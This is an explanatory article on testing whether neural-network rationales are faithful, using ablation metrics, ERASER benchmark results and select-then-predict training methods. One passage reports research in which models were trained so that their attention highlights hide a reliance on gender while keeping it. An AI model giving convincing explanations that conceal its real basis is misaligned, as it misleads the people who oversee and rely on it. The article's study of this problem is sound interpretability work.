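# Whether selected rationales faithfully explain neural network predictions: the evidence from ablation tests

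## What is a selected rationale, and what would make it faithful?

A selected rationale is the part of an input that someone offers as the reason for a neural network's prediction, such as a few words of a product review, entries in a loan application or regions of a photograph. Researchers produce rationales because a network's prediction comes out of a very long chain of arithmetic that nobody can read as an argument. A rationale is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave roughly this definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and Sun (2026) still uses it in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers check faithfulness indirectly, most often by ablation, which means removing part of the input and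 seeing how the prediction changes.

### A prediction and two highlighted words

In an invented example, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes) labels this film review positive with probability 0.94: "The first act drags, but the story is moving and the cast is superb." The words "moving" and "superb" appear in bold next to the label as the reason.

Each of the fourteen words is a *feature*, a unit of input that a tester can keep or remove. The network computes with long lists of numbers that stand for the words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished what a model computes with from what a person can understand. They describe a text by which words are present, and an image by which patches of similar neighbouring pixels are present, however the model represents them internally.

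In the last step of the computation, the network produces a raw score for each class, and a standard function converts these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on the gap $g$ between the scores and equals $1/(1+e^{-g})$. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 2.75 gives the 0.94 in the example. The probability measures how strongly the model supports its label, which can still be wrong. Testers prefer the probability to the label alone because it changes gradually. For example, the probability of "positive" could fall from 0.94 to 0.60 without changing the label.

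Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write a rationale as a set $R$ of feature positions, without weights. Here $R$ contains positions 9 and 14, and the other twelve words form its *complement*. Some researchers prefer "highlight". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to "rationale" because it attributes a human intention to what may be a purely mechanical selection. The word remains in use, and it also covers passages that human annotators mark as evidence for a label.

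### Where rationales come from

Many rationales are *post-hoc explanations*, computed for an already trained model that read the whole input. The usual procedure is to score every feature and keep the highest few. Three kinds of score are common. An attention score is the weight that a word's internal representation receives when the network adds up its representations of the words. A gradient score measures how sharply the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random subsets of the words, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily.

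The scores are estimates, and different methods can rank different words highest. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists several weaknesses of LIME. For instance, the contributions it assigns need not add up to the model's output, and a word that is absent or masked can still receive a score. The model also does not determine the cut-off, so researchers have to choose it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, kept as many words as human annotators had marked on average in each dataset. Keeping three words of the film review instead of two might have added "drags" or "but" to the rationale, with no change in the classifier.

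Other models select before they predict. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one component to pick a short piece of the text and another to predict from that piece alone. In their example, a beer review gives five stars for looks, and the model should pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that a selection is faithful because it is built into the model. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that should be tested in the same way as other explanation methods.

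### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not the model used it. "Moving" and "superb" are very plausible because almost any reader would have picked them, but this doesn't show that the classifier used them. Researchers often measure plausibility as overlap with words that human annotators marked. One measure in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, divides the number of words that appear in both selections by the number that appear in at least one. If an annotator had marked "drags" as well as the two words in bold, the overlap would be two thirds.

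Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary explanation system to show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who see the highlights make better decisions, because they can recognize a bad answer by its silly-looking explanation. The explanations are often plausible, but because the highlights are random, they never show how the model reached its answer.

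Real networks can do something close to this. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. They first cut the numbers of female surgeons and male non-surgeons tenfold, so that words like "he" and "Ms." became useful clues. One network put about half of its attention on such words and reached 96.4% accuracy, against 93.3% when the gender words were removed. When the researchers added a training penalty for attention to gender words, that attention fell below 0.1%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4% or slightly higher, still above 93.3%.

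Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies, fifty for each version of the attention scores. With the original highlights, they thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated ones, which fell on words such as "medicine", they thought it had influenced none. They found the manipulated highlights nearly as believable as the originals, rating them 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. Three readers are few, though they agreed almost perfectly. The experiment did not measure how much "medicine" contributed by itself, so the word may have influenced the predictions, but the students could not tell from the manipulated highlights that gender had influenced them too.

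A related experiment by Pruthi and colleagues suggests how a network can use a word that gets no attention. They forced a trained network's attention on gender pronouns to zero, and it still identified a person's gender correctly in over 99% of cases. Information from the pronouns had already passed into the representations of neighbouring words. A simpler network that couldn't pass information between words dropped to about 50%.

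*Correctness* is whether the selected feature really is good evidence for the label. An entirely faithful rationale can still be incorrect. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews. It has one weight per word, so anyone can see which words it uses. "Spielberg" had a strongly positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, but his name does not make a review favourable. To separate words like "Spielberg" from words like "enjoyable", Wang and Culotta looked for sentences with similar wording around a different word. They paired a positive phrase that ends "under the direction of spielberg" with one about a director called Kevin, which was also positive. When they swapped "refreshing" for "rare" in a similar way, the label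 turned negative.

For that classifier, "Spielberg" would be a faithful rationale, even though it is a poor reason to call a review positive. If Spielberg made a bad film, the classifier could label negative reviews of it as positive. More complex models can have the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that "Spielberg" ends up aligned with the genuinely positive words in film reviews.

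Developers often need to see when a model has a bad reason for its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labeled almost anything on a snowy background a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they also saw which image regions the predictions were based on, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A more plausible rationale, such as one outlining the animal's head, would have hidden the fault.

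### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will fail to match the model on some inputs. Counterexamples can therefore be found for any method, and they consider it unproductive to keep producing them. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful *enough* to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. In the film review, "moving" and "superb" might provide most of the support for "positive", while "but" adds a little by reducing the weight of the complaint before it. The two-word rationale would then be incomplete but still fairly faithful.

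In their view, a faithfulness test also should not use human opinions of an explanation's quality, because people can only report what looks reasonable to them. Nor should it use correct labels. Wrong predictions have causes just as right ones do, and a test that scores rationales higher for pointing to the right answer measures what the model should have done rather than what it did.

The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing explanation that is false about the model may be the worst outcome. US law already requires lenders to state their principal reasons for rejecting a consumer credit application, and Shanklin and colleagues explain that official guidance requires these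 reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Otherwise, a lender could name a harmless factor when the real reason was a protected characteristic.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a rival reading of the requirement, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This avoids referring to a reasoning process that nobody can see, but it makes the result depend partly on the observer, who may draw poor inferences from a good explanation.

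### The reasoning behind ablation

Ablation tests the model directly instead of relying on an observer's judgment. If the selected features drive the prediction, removing them should affect it, and keeping only them should be enough to produce it. Suppose deleting "moving" and "superb" from the film review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.58, and feeding in only those two words gives a probability of 0.91. Both results (the figures are invented, like the review) would support the claim that the classifier relied on the two words. If the probability had fallen only to 0.93 after the deletion, that would be evidence against the claim, however sensible the words looked.

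The tester compares the model's output with its own earlier output, without judging whether the review really is positive or whether "superb" is a good reason for thinking so. The test therefore measures neither correctness nor plausibility, and a rationale of "Spielberg" can pass even if a reader would find it implausible.

The two checks test different claims, though. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a set of words alone doesn't specify a claim about the model. It could mean that the prediction *depends* on these words or that the words *suffice* for it. They prove that tests of these two claims can rank the same two rationales in opposite orders, so a high score on one check is no substitute for the other check.

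Both checks also rest on two assumptions about deleting words. The first is that the probability changes because the information in the words is gone, not because of a side effect of the gap they leave. The second is that no other feature can substitute for the missing ones. Jacovi and Goldberg trace much of this style of testing to a broader assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They report that the field works with this assumption, but they don't endorse it.

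### Units other than words

The units in a rationale need not be words. In ERASER, annotators marked short spans in film reviews, but most of the other datasets have rationales made of whole sentences. The inputs range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) to clinical trial reports averaging 4,761, and a list of single words from a report that long would tell a reader very little. Some select-then-predict models pick entire paragraphs, according to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025). In question answering, the units may be passages or whole documents that a system has retrieved. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) treats the units of context that support an answer as the features to select.

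Units can also be more abstract than a piece of text. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that groups related entries in a loan application, such as several measures of credit history, into one factor that the lender can name in a letter to the applicant. To "remove" a factor, the procedure replaces the applicant's values for it with those of an approved reference profile. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) briefly describes concept bottleneck models, which predict a label from intermediate concepts that a tester can intervene on directly.

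A model can also select *hypotheses*, candidate statements in plain language such as "reviews that praise the cast are positive", and base its prediction on the ones it selects. The tester then sets a hypothesis's contribution to zero and leaves the review's text unchanged.

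## How is a rationale scored by removing it?

Both ablation checks compare the probabilities the model assigns to the class it predicted for the full input. DeYoung and colleagues turned these comparisons into two formulas for ERASER. Palikhe and colleagues call the formulas widely adopted, and *Disagreeing Rationales* applies them to hate-speech classifiers.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

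Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full input $x$. Let $m(x \setminus r)$ be the probability of the same class without the rationale $r$, and $m(r)$ its probability when the model sees only the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

High comprehensiveness counts in favour of the rationale, because it means that removing those words made the model less confident in its prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the rationale, so a low value is better.

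Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. If there are only two classes, removing the rationale changes the predicted label to "negative", with a probability of 0.65. Comprehensiveness still uses the probability of "positive", because subtracting 0.65 instead would understate the drop as 0.25.

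Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident in its prediction, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if those words were the reason for the prediction. This could happen if someone offered "drags" as the reason for a positive label. Negative sufficiency is less worrying. The rationale alone then supports the class more than the full text does, as might happen when the rest of the text contains a complaint that counted against the label.

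The terms "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" come from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which uses them as conditions on an ideal rationale. A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label exactly as the full text does. It is comprehensive if the rest of the text leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a fixed margin. These conditions concern the information the text contains about the label, whereas the ERASER scores measure how one trained model uses the text.

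The same paper adds a third condition, compactness, which limits the number of selected words and the number of separate pieces they form. Without it, the entire text would be a perfectly sufficient rationale. The ERASER formulas have the same weakness, since selecting everything gives a sufficiency of zero. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless rationales have similar lengths.

Equal length does not remove the conflict between the two scores that Shanklin and colleagues proved. Their example is a small artificial model with four features. On a scale where the full input has a probability of 1.0, the possible pairs include these:

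| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 have the best sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 have the best comprehensiveness. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively, so a tester who ranked them that way would choose features 1 and 2, the pair that does worst on both scores. Removing features one at a time doesn't show this because the effect of a feature in this model depends on which others are present.

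### From a ranking to a score

The formulas require a definite set of words, so testers keep only the top $k$ words of a ranking. ERASER sets $k$ to the average length of the human rationales, which is a very different share of the text in different datasets. In the training data, annotators marked about 27% of the words in pairs of short sentences, 9% in film reviews and just over 1% in articles about clinical trials.

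A single cut-off can flatter or penalise a ranking by accident, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over several. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and include the starting point, at which nothing is missing. If $r_0$ is the empty set and $r_1$ to $r_5$ are the five growing selections, then

$$\text{average comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k)\right]$$

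For example, suppose the probability falls by 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, an average of 0.23. If removing the top 1% of words in another ranking caused the full fall of 0.55, and removing more words changed nothing, the average would be 0.46. The second average is higher because that ranking puts the decisive words first, although both rankings end with the same fall.

The starting point always contributes zero, which lowers the average. If the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.90 on the full input, a ranking can score at most 0.75, even if removing its top 1% of words lowers that probability to zero. Averaged scores therefore look small compared with scores for a single rationale. The sufficiency average works the same way, except that the tester keeps the top words instead of removing them.

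Percentages also work less well on short texts. In a 16-word input, 1% and 5% are both less than one word, so those two steps can't distinguish between rankings. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports "soft" versions of both scores alongside the ordinary ones. The soft versions perturb words at random according to their attention weights, so they need no cut-off.

### Replacing pixels and counting removals

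The averaged score is adapted from a test for image classifiers. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its supposed importance to the classification. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random pixels, starting with the one the heatmap ranked highest. After each replacement, they recorded how far the classifier's score for the original class had fallen.

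They named their measure the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. On a graph of the class score against the number of replaced squares, a good heatmap produces a steep early fall and leaves a large area above the curve. For $L$ replacements, the measure is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

averaged over all images, where $f$ is the class score and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. Samek and colleagues made 100 replacements per image, which changed 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the influence of chance. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections. Their method extended an earlier test that flipped single black-and-white pixels.

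Samek and colleagues count a region as highly relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so they used random pixels rather than a specialised way of erasing it. Researchers call the method of erasing the *removal operator*. For text, ERASER deletes the words, while other researchers replace each word with a mask token, a neutral placeholder. All of these operators can produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, which makes a fall in the score harder to interpret.

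Samek and colleagues also replaced squares in random order, as a baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the best heatmaps on all three collections. This method passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Gradient-based heatmaps did poorly, and on one collection of scenes, which the classifier had not been trained on, they scored below the random order. Those heatmaps might still have looked reasonable to a person, so inspection alone could have missed how poorly they performed.

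Another way to score a ranking is to count how many items the tester must remove before the predicted class changes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with attention weights in text classifiers. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and continued down the ranking until the decision flipped. This removes a word's or sentence's internal representation at one layer but leaves the original text unchanged. If a different ranking flips the decision with fewer removals, the attention ranking did not put the most important items first.

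In ten of the sixteen models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking to flip the decision for more than half of the test documents. Attention still usually did better than a random order. Many decisions flipped only after a large share of the items had been removed. Serrano and Smith suspect that these networks spread the evidence from a few informative words across the representations of many others. Decisions flipped much sooner in models that mixed information only between close neighbours, or not at all, which supports that explanation.

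Flips are easy to understand but a coarse measure. In Serrano and Smith's main experiment with single weights, neither removing the highest weight nor removing a random one changed the decision in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) reports that removing the top word flips at most 14% of decisions, even with recent explanation methods. It also reports that measures based on flips are less effective than those based on probabilities, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. One reason is that the number of removals before a flip also depends on whether the model is biased towards certain classes.

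### The ERASER results

ERASER gave researchers a common set of tasks on which to run these tests, and it became the standard reference for later work. Its seven datasets are:

- Evidence Inference: whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome.
- BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.
- Movie Reviews: positive or negative film reviews.
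- FEVER: claims that a source text supports or refutes.
- MultiRC: reading questions whose answers depend on several sentences.
- CoS-E: multiple-choice questions that require common sense.
- e-SNLI: pairs of sentences, where the first may imply, contradict or leave open the second.

For five of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues combined BERT, a language model Google trained earlier on large amounts of text, with a recurrent network and an attention layer. The texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ were too long for BERT, so the researchers used simpler word representations for those two datasets. They ranked the words by attention, by gradients and with LIME. All three rankings explain the same classifier within a dataset, so differences between their scores come from the rankings.

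On Movie Reviews, the averaged scores were:

| Ranking | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random words | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The agreement score is 1 when every word the annotators marked ranks above every word they left unmarked. Attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, while LIME agreed least and had the highest comprehensiveness. Judging the methods by plausibility would therefore have put them in the wrong order for comprehensiveness. Across the benchmark's seven datasets, attention had the best agreement on five and LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six.

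Random words still scored 0.058 because removing almost any words can disturb a prediction somewhat. LIME scored 0.187, so its advantage over random words is 0.129. *ICE* (2026) describes cases in which random words score about as high as the rationale, so a raw score means little without this baseline.

On Evidence Inference, gradients had the highest comprehensiveness of any ranking, at only 0.046. LIME scored 0.006 and attention −0.002, about the same as random words at −0.001. But attention's agreement with the human highlights was 0.506, while no other ranking exceeded 0.016. Attention picked out many of the passages that medical experts had marked, but deleting its top words barely changed the classifier's average confidence.

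This classifier was also poor at its task. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.429, compared with 0.970 for film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences between rankings tend to be marginal when a model performs poorly overall. A low score for a ranking may therefore mean either that it missed the important words or that no small group of words had much influence on this model, and a tester can't tell which from the score.

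ERASER did not apply these tests to every model. Some of its models, like that of Lei and colleagues, select passages before they predict. DeYoung and colleagues considered these models faithful by construction, because it is known which passages the predicting component used, and reported only the models' agreement with human highlights. In a footnote, they added that this assumes the selecting and predicting components are independent. They offered the formulas as a starting point and did not claim they were the best available.

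### How human rationales score

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found that human highlights often do not do well in the ablation tests. The study used four of the ERASER datasets, along with a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and a set of short excerpts from film reviews. Its classifiers ranged from logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word, to RoBERTa, a more powerful relative of BERT.

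The human rationales had a comprehensiveness of only about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate model overall, but on five of the six datasets the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the simpler models. The same highlighted words can therefore score better or worse depending on the classifier.

Individual examples suggest several reasons why an annotator's rationale can score poorly. In one, the classifier had to check whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's selection left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.995, nearly the worst possible value. (Sufficiency here is the fall in probability, as in ERASER; Carton and colleagues report one minus that fall.) In another, a comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one. Comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other attack remained after the marked one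 was removed.

Sometimes a poor score is due to the model. One sentence pair describes a man who "sits" on a couch and then is "laying down" on it. Carton and colleagues consider the human rationale sufficient, but its score was 0.998, which they attribute to the classifier not having learned how the two words are related. As a measure of faithfulness, the score correctly reflects that the model did not use the words as a person would, but it is not evidence that the annotator chose badly.

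### Correcting for an empty input

A different problem arises with the friendly Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one ." Annotators had to mark personal attacks, and there were none, so the rationale was empty. The classifier predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text, so the empty rationale got a seemingly excellent sufficiency score of 0.029 just by reproducing that default prediction.

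Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, the fall in probability when the model receives an empty input $\varnothing$:

$$N = m(x) - m(\varnothing)$$

They divide by it to obtain normalised scores. In ERASER's direction, these are

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x) - m(x \setminus r)}{N}$$

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{m(x) - m(r)}{N}$$

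They count negative differences as zero and cap the results at one. Their version of normalised sufficiency is one minus this fraction, so higher is better. Both fractions are undefined when $N$ is zero, which happens when the model is just as confident without any text.

In the earlier example, the three probabilities were 0.90, 0.35 and 0.85. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 on an empty input, $N$ is 0.60. Normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92, and normalised sufficiency is 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08, so the rationale accounts for nearly all of the text's contribution. If the empty input scored 0.80 instead, $N$ would be only 0.10 and normalised sufficiency would rise to 0.50, meaning the rationale supplied half of the text's contribution. For the friendly comment, the empty rationale gets a normalised sufficiency of 1, the worst possible.

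On FEVER, removing the human rationale seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones until the scores were normalised. The two classes were then about even, so Carton and colleagues attribute the original gap to the model's bias. Similar gaps between classes remained on Movie Reviews and MultiRC. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so the same rationale may score differently on two equally accurate versions of a model.

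To find out what a rationale with a middling score contains, Carton and colleagues also deleted a growing random share of its words and recalculated both normalised scores each time. If the remaining words still support the prediction, the rationale contained more words than it needed, and the extra words could be irrelevant or redundant. Comprehensiveness helps to separate the two, because the deleted words return to the complement. Redundant words are informative individually, so the model recovers its prediction quickly once a few of them are back, whereas irrelevant words make no difference. By this test, the human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks were highly redundant, while the words marked in e-SNLI tended to be informative only in combination.

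### Comparing scores between models

A model's output on an empty input does not reveal every relevant difference between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each have four features and add up the weights of those present. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Because the models only add, the weights are a perfectly faithful explanation.

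Removing the features in order of weight lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. It lowers the second model's output by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer features. Dividing by the null difference would not change either score, since both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 on an empty input.

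Edin and colleagues instead compare a ranking's average with the lowest and highest averages that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

On this scale, both perfect explanations have a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps the few best partial orders at each step. With BERT, this search took about a minute for an input of a hundred features.

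The limits varied widely in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable average was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared uncorrected scores across models, and they think some of those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

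Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It rarely changed the order of explanation methods within one model, although Edin and colleagues did not test enough models and tasks to rule out such changes. ERASER's comparison of LIME with attention on film reviews is therefore fairly safe from this objection, because both methods explain the same classifier. A comparison of LIME's 0.187 on film reviews with its 0.437 on e-SNLI is more vulnerable, because those scores come from different models and very different texts.

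## How does a model learn to select its own rationale?

A select-then-predict model learns which words to keep while it learns to predict. Most later designs build on the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues, in which one network, the *selector*, picks the words and another, the *predictor*, receives only those words. The training data contain texts and labels but no human-marked rationales, so the selector has to learn by trial and error which words the predictor needs.

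### From probabilities to a mask

The selector gives each word a probability of being kept. It then draws a *mask* $z$, a list with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word dropped. If "superb" has a probability of 0.9, about nine masks in ten include it. The probability depends on context, because the selector reads the text in both directions. In one version of the model, each choice also depends on the earlier choices, which makes it easier to pick whole phrases.

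For a text $x$ with the true rating $y$, the cost of a mask is

$$\text{cost}(z) = \lVert \text{pred}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the predictor's squared error when given only the selected words. The second counts those words. Without this length penalty, the selector could keep every word. The third counts the switches between kept and dropped words. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text cause two switches, while three scattered words cause six. The researchers choose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

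The error term rewards sufficiency because it falls when the rationale alone predicts the rating well. Nothing in the formula rewards comprehensiveness. If a review praises a beer's colour twice, the selector can drop one of the remarks to reduce the length penalty. The error term also differs slightly from the ERASER sufficiency score, because it compares the rationale's prediction with the true rating, while ERASER compares it with the prediction from the full text.

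### Learning from sampled masks

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which show how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. If a word's probability rises from 0.600 to 0.601, the sampled mask almost always stays the same, and very occasionally a zero jumps to a one. The loss for a sampled mask therefore provides no useful gradient for training the selector.

The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. But the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average 145 words, and a text of that length has more than $10^{43}$ possible masks. They therefore estimated the slope with REINFORCE, a method from 1992, which relies on the identity

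$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\text{cost}(z) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn by the selector, so a few draws are enough for an estimate. The cost enters only as a number, and nobody has to differentiate through the mask. The predictor learns from the same draws with ordinary gradients.

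These estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the selector keeps "superb" with probability 0.6, and the loss is 0.1 with the word and 0.5 without it. The true slope with respect to the probability is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so raising the probability would lower the average loss. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and a draw that drops it gives −0.5/0.4, or −1.25. Neither is close to −0.4, and the estimate from the better selection has the wrong sign. Lei and colleagues suggested adding techniques to reduce this variance.

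### The beer reviews

The reviews came from the website BeerAdvocate, where drinkers rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. In 994 reviews, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence described. Lei and colleagues measured precision, the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Their model reached 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, while selecting 7% to 14% of the text. A model that selected the words with the highest attention scores reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

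This precision measures plausibility. Lei and colleagues had also made the task easier. The correlation between a beer's ratings averaged 63.5%, which they thought could confuse the model, so for each aspect they trained on the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect was hardest to predict from the other ratings. They left out taste because it remained too closely correlated with the overall rating.

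### Continuous masks

To avoid REINFORCE, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, let mask values fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Their selector outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, for each word. The model draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$k = \left(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad z = \min\left(1, \max(0,\, -0.1 + 1.2k)\right)$$

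The second step stretches the value slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it to that range, so many words get a mask value of exactly 0 or 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, for example, a $u$ of 0.1 gives 0, a $u$ of 0.5 gives about 0.58 and a $u$ of 0.9 gives 1. The randomness comes only from $u$, which does not depend on the selector. For a fixed $u$, an unclipped mask value changes smoothly with $a$ and $b$, so the selector can be trained with ordinary gradients.

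The formula also makes it possible to calculate the expected number of kept words exactly. Lei and colleagues had to try different penalty weights until the rationales had a suitable length. Bastings and colleagues could specify a percentage of text and let training adjust the weight. At the same lengths, their precision on the beer reviews was higher than that of their own reimplementation of the older design:

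| Selection method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled mask with REINFORCE | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Continuous mask | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, the continuous version reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE version and 47.4% for a classifier that read every word. But its training still rewards only sufficiency, and it can partly keep a word, with a mask value such as 0.58, which makes the boundary of the rationale less clear.

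Many current models use a related shortcut, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. It gives the predictor a mask of zeros and ones but calculates the selector's gradient as if the mask were continuous. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes the selector-predictor framework with this method, a prediction loss that encourages sufficiency, and a penalty for rationales that miss a target length.

### A third player for the complement

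*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* addresses the missing reward for comprehensiveness with a *complement predictor*. This third network tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ the complement predictor's loss, the selector pays an extra penalty of

$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h,\ 0\}$$

where $h$ is a margin that the researchers choose. Suppose $h$ is 0.5 and the losses are 0.2 from the rationale and 0.3 from the complement. The penalty is then 0.4, and it disappears only when the complement predictor's loss reaches 0.7. The complement predictor keeps learning to use whatever clues remain, so the selector has to move them into the rationale, as far as the length limit allows.

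One review in the paper calls a beer really cloudy and "pretty gross", with no head and no lacing. The design of Lei and colleagues selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. The full three-player model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The three-player model's selector also receives the label that an ordinary classifier predicts from the full text. This improves accuracy but makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words, which is another reason to include the complement player.

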